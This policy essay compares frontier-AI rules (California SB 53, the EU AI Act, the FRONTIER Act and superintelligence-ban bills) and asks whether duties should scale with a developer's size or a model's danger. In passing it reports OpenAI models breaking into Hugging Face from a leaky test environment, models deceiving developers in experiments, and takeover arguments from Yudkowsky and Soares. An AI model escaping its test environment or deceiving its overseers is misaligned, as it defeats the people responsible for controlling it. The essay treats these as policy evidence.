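Under the EU's AI Act, providers of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within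 two weeks. It must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computation used. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a list of what the Commission may consider, including the size of the model and its training data, its test results, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. California has no comparable process, so a model below 10^26 operations stays outside SB 53 until the legislature amends the law.

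The Act treats several groups differently:

- **Open-source developers** need not supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk.
- **Small firms** have no exemption. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, asks for simpler ways for them to comply.
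- **Researchers** fall outside the Act if they develop and use a model solely for scientific research. The Act also leaves out research and development on any model before it reaches the market.
- **Military, defence and national security** systems fall outside it when that is their only purpose, whether a ministry or a private company makes them.

The rules for counting computation also differ from California's. Another recital includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, along with initial training and fine-tuning. In distillation, the computation a teacher model uses to prepare the student's training data should therefore count, but the natural reading excludes the computation used to train the teacher.

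### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

No federal statute in the United States does the same work as these laws. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It combines the usual 10^26 operations with tests of both revenue and spending. In the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the tests look back over 36 months and count a developer's affiliates:

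| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department |
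| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verification organisation with continuing access to unredacted records |

A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. In the top tier, the verification organisation checks whether a developer follows its own framework and judges whether it has reduced catastrophic risk far enough. If the organisation finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

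Only the bill's upper tiers are limited to a "handful of companies" that excludes start-ups, which is how Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, described the whole bill in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A start-up that trains a frontier model still has the basic duties, which require more than California's. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) includes risk assessments in the report that every frontier developer must publish. The Secretary's emergency power also covers every frontier developer, so the Secretary could suspend a start-up's training or internal use of a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

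An earlier draft, which the same two members circulated in June as the Great American AI Act, was more lenient toward start-ups. It counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A law firm's analysis, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), warned that the draft could also override the three state laws. A well-funded laboratory with no products to sell might then have had no duties under either the federal act or those state laws. The July bill kept the $50 million figure but moved it up to the second tier.

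The July bill would have made it hard to extend regulation to smaller developers. The official in charge could have raised the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by regulation, but could not have lowered them. Yet under the U.S. House of Representatives text, that official must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, which generally let developers reach a given capability with less computation. The bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. If California later decided that smaller developers had become dangerous, it might not have been allowed to act, and the federal agency could not have lowered its threshold to cover them.

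Trahan has since changed the second part of this in a revised bill, which she summarized in November. State laws that are more protective would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of that month, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July tiers are therefore the best guide to the bill's coverage, but they may change.

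### Other proposals in Congress

Two stronger proposals followed. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) and now have a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Trahan's revision. All three proposals concern the most advanced models and would let the government block a dangerous one.

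The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act differ in when a developer would first have to deal with the government. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the company would test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before release. For a developer that sells nothing and doesn't release its models, this difference could matter more than any revenue threshold. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

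The AI Kill Switch Act has much narrower coverage. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a system, but only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and the company had earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering that system to others. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so both exclusions would apparently have applied.

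California's definitions leave a similar gap. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody reported a death or injury at Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control. OpenAI belongs in the top tier of almost any scheme, so a law can cover the right developer and still not require it to report the event people most want to know about.

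Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework that is not yet a bill, comes closest to covering "all orgs", as Elon Musk called for in 2020. It would require every AI company to have a public charter. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide on the rest. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a business that only uses AI would need a charter.

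Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

### What the White House asks for

The executive branch has been acting without a new statute. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to make such reviews compulsory and have the National Security Agency do the testing.

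By December, practice had moved well beyond the June order. Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. They report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and they mention no exception for small developers. If "frontier developer" means the same as it does in California, a start-up with one very large model would need an auditor by then, which SB 53 does not require even of Google.

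### Six developers under three sets of rules

Six hypothetical developers show how these rules would work. Each except the government laboratory offers its model, or a service using it, in both California and the EU.

A technology giant has trained a model using 10^27 operations, takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, and has spent more than $10 billion on AI in the past three years. It falls in the top tier under every law and bill discussed here.

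A start-up has raised $3 billion, has no revenue and offers a free preview of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. In California it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must provide a basic report but not a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act it would stay in the bottom tier even after spending all $3 billion, because it does not meet the revenue test. In Europe its lack of revenue makes no difference, and its model's training compute is twenty times the threshold for systemic risk.

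A small firm distils a strong teacher model into a 10-billion-parameter one, using the 8.6 × 10^23 operations calculated above. That is less than a hundredth of the American threshold. In the EU, the firm probably has the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, if the teacher's computation counts. The Commission could designate the new model as a systemic risk if it proved unusually capable.

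Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would apply to a retailer that licenses a frontier model for customer service but trains no models itself, even if it had $20 billion in annual sales. The EU's duties for model providers would not apply either, though the retailer would have some duties as a user of AI, such as disclosing any deepfakes it produces.

If a foreign laboratory publishes the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the model is below the American threshold of 10^26 but above the European threshold of 10^25. The laboratory loses the EU's open-source exemption and must meet the full set of EU duties unless it can rebut the presumption that the model poses systemic risk.

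The last case is a US federal laboratory that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations for government use. A state generally cannot regulate the federal government, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. If a contractor runs the laboratory, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the federal contract. The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity, and covers only organisations operating in interstate or foreign commerce. The EU could treat the laboratory as a provider if the laboratory put a civilian model on the European market, but not while it kept the model for defence work in the US.

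| Developer | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant, 10^27 operations | Large frontier developer: all duties | Very large: all duties, including continuing outside verification | Systemic risk: all duties |
| Start-up, no revenue, 2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer: basic duties, no fines under the Act | Bottom tier: model reports, incident reports, emergency orders | Systemic risk: all duties |
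| Small firm that distils a strong model | None | None | Probably ordinary model duties; the Commission could add more |
| Retailer that licenses a model | None | None | No model duties; some as a user of AI |
| Foreign open-weights laboratory, 5 × 10^25 | None | None | Systemic risk, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| US federal laboratory, over 10^26 | Probably none | Probably none | None unless it markets a civilian model in the EU |

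A change of owner can alter these results even if the model stays the same. Suppose the retailer buys the start-up after the start-up has spent $2 billion on AI. The retailer's sales would then count towards the start-up's revenue, so the start-up would become a large frontier developer in California and have to publish a safety framework. It would presumably also move up to the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, although the bill's definition of an affiliate, read literally, covers only control through an intermediary, which looks like a drafting error. If an investor took a minority stake without gaining control, the start-up's obligations would stay the same, however rich the investor was.

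The start-up would also have fewer duties if it kept the model secret. California requires the basic report only when a developer releases a model, and it requires the quarterly summary of risks from internal use only from large developers. The start-up would still have to report incidents and respect its employees' right to speak to the authorities. The FRONTIER Act's model report likewise depends on release, although in an emergency the Secretary of Commerce could still stop the start-up from using a model internally. In Europe, the start-up would have almost no duties until it put the model, or a product that relied on it, on the market.

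## The view that equal danger calls for equal rules

Under California's law, a start-up with a very large model has far fewer duties than a rich company with the same model. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that this contradicts the law's own purpose. "A 10^26-FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it," he wrote in *More on SB 53* (Chilson, 2025), while the legislature was finishing the bill. If legislators worry about what a model can do, the developer's revenue is irrelevant. Chilson attributed the exemption to the coalition-building that Senator Wiener needed to pass the bill.

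Chilson thinks the risks are small, that SB 53 would hardly reduce them, and that its costs exceed its benefits for companies of all sizes. He argues only that if danger justifies a duty, low revenue shouldn't remove it, and he was not asking for more regulation. Someone who accepts his argument can conclude either that the law should cover small developers fully or that it should cover nobody. Anyone who wants the wider law has to show separately that the danger is real.

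If an AI agent destroys a hospital's records, the hospital is no better off because the agent's developer has only 30 employees, and it may have more trouble getting compensation. SB 53 is about incidents that could cause over $1 billion in damage, which would bankrupt most start-ups. A firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes has too little to fear from a lawsuit, which economists call the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. Safety rules set in advance therefore arguably matter more for small firms than for large ones.

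General rules are also harder to adjust in favour of particular companies. California's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million in about two months of bargaining, and a later legislature could move it again with particular companies in mind. Chilson adds that such thresholds favour large buyers who can pay a smaller, exempt party to do the regulated work. SB 53's affiliate rule stops a large company from avoiding the threshold by putting a model in a subsidiary, but it does not cover independent contractors. The threshold also applies to companies outside the AI industry. Chilson cites a figure of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them would have full duties from its first frontier model, while a specialist laboratory with no sales would not.

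### Newsom's veto

Gavin Newsom used a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. Newsom (2024) wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models can also be dangerous.

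He did not name such a model. A possible example comes from Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarised a series of expert workshops held in 2023. They say that an advanced form of a narrow model like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could pose serious risks. A law written for general-purpose models would not cover it, however low the compute threshold was.

Newsom also complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting. His complaint favours regulating uses, which would shift some duties from large developers to the hospitals and banks that use their models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that nobody can enforce restrictions on use against all users, let alone against the systems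 themselves, so the rules have to apply during development. The break-ins of 2026 support his argument because they happened during tests.

Newsom's warning applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. In his defence, SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Wrongly leaving a model out of such a law does less harm than leaving it out of one that requires developers to prevent catastrophes.

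### A ban without exceptions

The strictest version of the view is that nobody should build certain systems at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this position on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, which is not the same as giving the system a goal that its developers chose. They conclude that a superintelligence would probably end up with aims nobody wanted, would pursue them with resources that people need, and would win any conflict, so humanity would not survive to learn from the mistake and try again.

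This argument doesn't depend on who the developer is, because a careful non-profit and a reckless start-up would use the same methods and get the same result. In a 2023 essay for Time magazine, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The book proposes a treaty under which nobody could own more than a few advanced chips without international monitoring. It gives eight of the best chips of 2024 as a possible limit, which would affect many university departments and small firms.

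A ban of this kind exempts no developer because, if each is very likely to cause disaster, stopping most of them barely reduces the risk. Suppose five developers are each about to build a superintelligence, and each independently has a 95% chance of losing control of it with fatal results. Disaster is then almost certain, and stopping four of the five lowers the chance only to 95%. If each had a 10% chance instead, the total risk would be 41% (1 − 0.9^5), and stopping four would cut it to 10%. The case for exempting no one therefore depends heavily on how likely each developer is to cause disaster. People who think that chance is modest can reasonably value a partial ban, although they would still need a reason to exempt the fifth developer.

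Exemptions are also a problem at lower estimates of the risk. If only small laboratories could continue, investors and researchers would move to them, and they would soon catch up with the larger developers that had stopped. Those developers would see a rival overtaking them and press for the ban's repeal.

Many AI researchers reject the premises. Some expect abilities to grow gradually enough for developers to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on a system too weak to overpower anyone may fail on one strong enough to do so. The case for a ban depends more on this disagreement than on the size or character of developers.

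Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a version of the ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in late September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a similar effort in the UK.

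Sanders and Casar say in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that "no person or entity" may build the prohibited systems. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and organisations what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The summary includes no small-business exemption. It is less clear whether the ban would bind the federal government, since American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government. On Yudkowsky's reasoning, a secret government project would be the most worrying exception, because it would have the most resources and the least outside scrutiny.

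A national law also exempts every foreign developer. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people object to a mandatory pause at home before any such agreement exists. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that the bill is unlikely to pass, and President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

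A universal ban on superintelligence doesn't burden firms that could never build it, whereas a universal duty to write a safety framework burdens every developer it covers, including harmless ones. The ban keeps this advantage only while the law bans superintelligence itself. If the law also restricts steps toward superintelligence or the chips needed to build it, it burdens ordinary developers too.

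### What counts as "advanced"

Even a law that covers everyone has to define what it prohibits or what brings someone under it. The sponsors of the ban changed their definition of superintelligence in September. At the beginning of the month, their summary defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the definition was AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, as reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Only the earlier wording would ban a system that equals people at many tasks but surpasses them at few. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

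The bill's temporary pause applies instead to advanced systems, generally defined as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train or fine-tune such a system. So a bill meant to protect humanity from any developer would still let developers keep developing systems below that threshold, unless those systems showed one of the traits that the bill bans separately.

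Toner and Fist point out that "frontier" can mean either the most capable models at any given time or all models above a fixed level of risk. They prefer to regulate the first group, because its abilities are the least understood. People who believe that equal danger calls for equal rules seem committed to the second definition. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, it could still do so in 2028, even if fifty better models exist by then, though governments may also have better defences.

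### The trouble with counting computation

A compute threshold applies regardless of who the developer is. The idea relies on scaling laws, which let developers use the amount of computation and data in a model's initial training to forecast its error in predicting text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that this error corresponds reasonably well to useful abilities, although models sometimes develop abilities nobody predicted. Regulators could therefore track purchases of chips and energy, and expect new dangers to come from the largest training runs. Toner and Fist add that computation is fairly easy to measure and that the cost of large runs automatically leaves small developers out. The threshold therefore favours small developers in practice.

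The 10^26-operation threshold has little scientific basis. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models become especially likely to cause catastrophes at that point. Supporters of SB 1047 chose the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not object to rough proxies, which laws use all the time, but they think this one is bad and getting worse.

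The main example is reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024 and trained to work through a problem before answering. On many tasks, o1 does better when it runs for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The method soon became standard across the industry. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^17 to write a million. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one doesn't, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases. A developer can also run hundreds of small models as a team, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this is safer than one large model just because each member took less training.

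SB 53 counts the computation used for reinforcement learning but not the computation a model uses to answer users. Counting both would create a different problem, because a harmless chatbot with enough users would eventually exceed any threshold.

Compute thresholds also miss abilities that a model inherits from another. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado lists several ways besides distillation to derive a capable model cheaply from an existing one. A developer can prune parameters that contribute little, store the remaining ones less precisely, or convert the model into a mixture of experts. The small firm in the earlier distillation example used 8.6 × 10^23 operations, which doesn't reflect what its model inherited. Adding the computation that trained the teacher would raise the figure to about 9.7 × 10^25, just under the American threshold, and anyone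 else who distilled the same teacher would start from almost the same number. But that method would rate the small model as nearly equal to one forty times its size.

Even a statute that looks clear can leave disputes over which computing power to count. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Chilson takes this to mean that a company adapting someone else's model has no duties. A reader of his essay asked why the original run would not count towards that company's total. If a court did count it, a firm could become a frontier developer by spending a few hundred dollars to adapt a large open-weight model.

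Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a stranger case, in which a developer's most powerful model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor with less computation than the threshold. The successor might be more dangerous than the first model, and it exists only because of a model the law covers. A legislator could cover the successor too, but would then have to say how much of the discovery came from the model and how much from human researchers, and whether the successor's own discoveries count.

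Where the count is disputable, developers have a reason to choose the version that keeps them under the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this with the American rule that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large sums into smaller ones. Congress eventually made such splitting itself a crime, and an AI law could likewise forbid developers to arrange their training to avoid the threshold. But regulators would have to audit training runs to enforce such a rule, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the cost to both regulators and developers would be substantial, with no matching gain in safety.

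Finally, a fixed threshold goes out of date. No model had reached 10^26 operations when President Biden's executive order adopted the figure in 2023. Maldonado reports that Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more developers, including some whose models are modest by the standards of the time. Meanwhile, better training methods let other developers build models with dangerous abilities using fewer operations than the threshold. The two errors do not cancel out, because they affect different developers.

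### The trouble with testing for danger

If danger is what matters, regulators could measure it instead. Under a capability trigger, a developer of any size would have duties once its model could, for example, break into well-defended computers by itself or help a novice make a biological weapon. A large developer would have no such duties if its model was harmless, however large the model.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how hard it is to word such a rule. It lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the first as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's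 models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's use in research. Whether that counts as "greatly" is debatable. But the sponsors said in their press release that current models can automate research and hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By that description, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already use, even though Casar has said it would not pause all AI. The list also includes the capacity to deceive humans, which, read broadly, could cover some very small chatbots.

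Timing would remain a problem even with clearer wording. Dangerous abilities tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that it may sometimes be indeterminate whether a partly trained model has them. Researchers also disagree about what the evidence means, such as whether a model that tries to deceive its developers in an experiment would do so in ordinary use.

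The most serious objection is that a developer that takes on new duties only once it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look. It might skip a test, run a weak version, or keep the result to itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on large developers for most of what it knows about the risks. The problem is probably worse with small developers, since a start-up could truthfully report finding no dangerous abilities without having looked for any, and outside testers have less reason to examine its models.

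Criminal law partly addresses the incentive not to test. The ban's penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer who suspected that a model was dangerous and deliberately avoided testing it might well count as reckless, but one who never suspected anything probably would not. A more direct solution is to require tests from every developer above some other threshold and base any further duties on the results. That removes the reward for not testing, but the other threshold is likely to be based on compute, with the faults already described.

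Ball and Ramakrishnan's deeper objection to both kinds of trigger is that a model is often the wrong thing to measure. A developer might have a highly capable agent that knows no secrets about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows some. Neither is very dangerous alone, but the two together might be. A rule about models also would not cover a poorly guarded algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that duties should depend mainly on the developer's spending. But their examples also support the case against exempting small firms. If danger depends on security and staff as well as on the model, two developers with identical models may not be equally dangerous, and a small firm with two security engineers could easily be the more dangerous one.

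### Presumptions, updates and agencies

The European Union puts the burden of proof on developers that use more than 10^25 operations of computation, who have to show that their models pose no systemic risk. Toner and Fist describe this approach as casting a broad net and letting companies exempt themselves. Its great merit is that it reverses the incentive not to test, because developers need good test results to be exempt. Below the threshold, developers still have an incentive not to test, although the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

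Caputo doubts that this will be as flexible in practice as it is on paper. The Commission's staff can't examine every general-purpose model, so he expects the 10^25 figure to be the actual cutoff in most cases. Officials could keep watch on a few well-known companies, but if new methods let many more developers build powerful systems, officials might not know which to examine. This weakness matters most for small, obscure developers, whom an equal rule is supposed to cover.

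According to Maldonado, a developer's rebuttal succeeds if the developer shows that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. That suits a regulator who wants to concentrate on the frontier, but it also lets a model escape the rules because other models have improved, even though it is as dangerous as before.

Regular updating has the same problem. The Commission can amend its thresholds to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware, and the ban bill would have its new department adjust the 10^25 figure every year. Under S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill with a 10^26 threshold, the Energy Secretary could propose a different definition for Congress to approve, according to a summary by Congress Docket. All of these would keep a threshold from becoming absurd, but updating can mean either raising it or lowering it. A regulator who wants to keep the list of covered models short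 will tend to raise the threshold over time, whereas one concerned with danger would often have to lower it, since later developers can do more with less computation.

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and revise it regularly, in consultation with companies. This is probably the best way to get an accurate definition, if the agency has enough expert staff and can test models itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even a competent body could keep a compute threshold useful for long, but they accept that a cautious rule for models with clearly dangerous abilities might be reasonable.

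However, an agency with discretion is easier to influence than a fixed threshold. The companies it consults will mostly be those that can afford to send experts, and each yearly change to the definition gives them a chance to argue for a version that spares their own models. Legislators who want equal rules in order to prevent favouritism may therefore prefer a crude threshold, while those who want equally dangerous models treated alike will want expert judgement. Legislators could reduce this conflict by requiring the agency to publish its tests and reasons, and by letting a court review its decisions.

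### Medicines and aircraft

Drug and aircraft regulation seem to show that a country can apply the same safety rules to companies of different sizes. In the United States, a small biotechnology firm must meet the same legal standard as Pfizer to prove that a new drug is safe and effective. The regulator can waive the application fee for a small firm's first drug without lowering that standard. Likewise, a start-up that designs an airliner needs the same certification as Boeing.

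Aviation's lighter rules mostly depend on the aircraft and how people use it. A powered ultralight with one seat and an empty weight under 254 pounds needs no certificate of airworthiness, but its pilot may not fly it over crowded areas. Amateurs who build a plane for their own education or recreation also avoid full design certification. They can't carry paying passengers, so most of the risk stays with them. For the same reason, an AI law could exempt a student who trains a small model at home.

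American drug law has an exemption closer to the one in dispute. Pharmacies that mix, or compound, medicines for individual patients do not need approval for each mixture. The New England Compounding Center had a pharmacy licence but made injections in bulk, and in 2012 its contaminated batches caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis that killed more than 60 people. In response, Congress created a separate category for large compounders and kept the exemption for ordinary pharmacies. The case supports exempting people who can do only limited harm, and making sure they lose the exemption once they can do more.

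The comparison may not extend far to AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and that a pill already on the market rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does. An AI system can become riskier overnight if the developer changes it or someone finds a way around its safeguards. They think banks are a better comparison. Aviation is somewhat closer to AI than medicine is, because regulators also inspect factories and order repairs to planes already in service.

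Drug and aviation regulators can also ask for established tests, such as clinical trials or proof that a wing will bear a given load, and compare the results with a standard. SB 53 sets no such standard for AI, so extending its safety framework requirement to small developers would give every developer the same duty but let each decide how much risk is acceptable.

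## The view that duties should grow with the developer's size

Some writers want AI law to place most of its requirements on a few very large developers, because they think those developers create the gravest risks. American bank regulation works in a similar way. As Bommasani and colleagues note, the Dodd-Frank Act treats a bank with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve scrutinizes it more closely. A small bank makes the same kinds of loans, but its failure usually does less damage to everyone else.

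### A trigger based on research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for this approach in July 2025. Their sample wording for a statute covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It counts only work meant to produce models trained on large and varied data that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. This excludes spending on software that classifies images or processes insurance claims. On a natural reading, it also excludes spending on an advanced successor to AlphaFold, the kind of narrow model that Toner and Fist worried about.

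The $1 billion figure is an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine the two tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid in which a developer would come under the law by training a single model with 10^26 operations, but the duties would apply to the whole company. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step. By their count, five to ten American firms were doing frontier work in 2025.

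The proposal specifies whom the law would cover but not what it would require. The duties could be as light as disclosing the company's riskiest activities or as heavy as the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face. In between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they may disagree with each other about what the law should require.

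Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies that such a law would cover. He started on 6 July 2026, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), an announcement by FAI, a think tank where he worked. He told Axios that he would help shape the company's policy on frontier AI and its internal governance. The 2025 paper predates both that job and an earlier one at the White House.

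### Why the company rather than the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think much of the danger lies in how a company operates. A flaw in one part of a developer can spread to the rest. If a developer uses a subtly misaligned model to train its successors or detect intruders, everything the model helps train or monitor becomes suspect. If a disloyal employee corrupts the process for testing models, the company can no longer rely on any of its test results. How dangerous a model is also depends on the staff, strategies and other systems around it, for example when a developer uses it to trade on financial markets.

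The break-in at Hugging Face fits this account well, since the failures included a leaky test environment and missed warnings. A rule that applied only when a developer released a model would not have covered these failures.

This argument supports regulating companies, but it doesn't show that the law should single out large ones. A start-up with 20 employees also has secrets to guard, staff to vet and models in internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give two separate reasons for drawing the line at $1 billion.

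One argument for basing duties on the developer is that companies change more slowly than models. Legislators who know little about AI can keep track of which firms spend the most, whereas the link between a model's training compute and its abilities keeps shifting. Ball extends this argument in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He expects that a capability that takes enormous computing resources to train today will take much less within 6 to 18 months. He also thinks that models may one day learn continuously, with parameters that change hourly and differ between users. A law that applies to each "new model" would then be hard to apply. Under a developer-based law, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, whatever it called the systems involved. Between those reports,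 it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

The group of leading companies has changed slowly so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led when the paper appeared and still do. But Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build a hugely influential and potentially risky model, and a list of the biggest spenders might not have included it in time.

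The other reason is that regulators have limited attention. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even with unlimited money, few officials would have the technical knowledge to supervise frontier developers, so a law that covers many firms leaves them too little time for each. Ball later gave an extreme example in Hyperdimensional, writing that staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared.

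This is probably the best argument for a size threshold, because it is about which developers to inspect first and doesn't assume that small developers are safe. It would weaken if governments hired many more experts, or if AI systems could do much of the inspecting, which Ball himself thinks is possible.

### Split companies and cheap dangers

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a large developer might divide its research among several companies so that none of them spends $1 billion. They reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners when someone abuses it, labour law can treat closely integrated firms as one employer, and banking regulators ask whether the same people control several institutions. Evasion would also be easy to notice, since so few companies are near the frontier.

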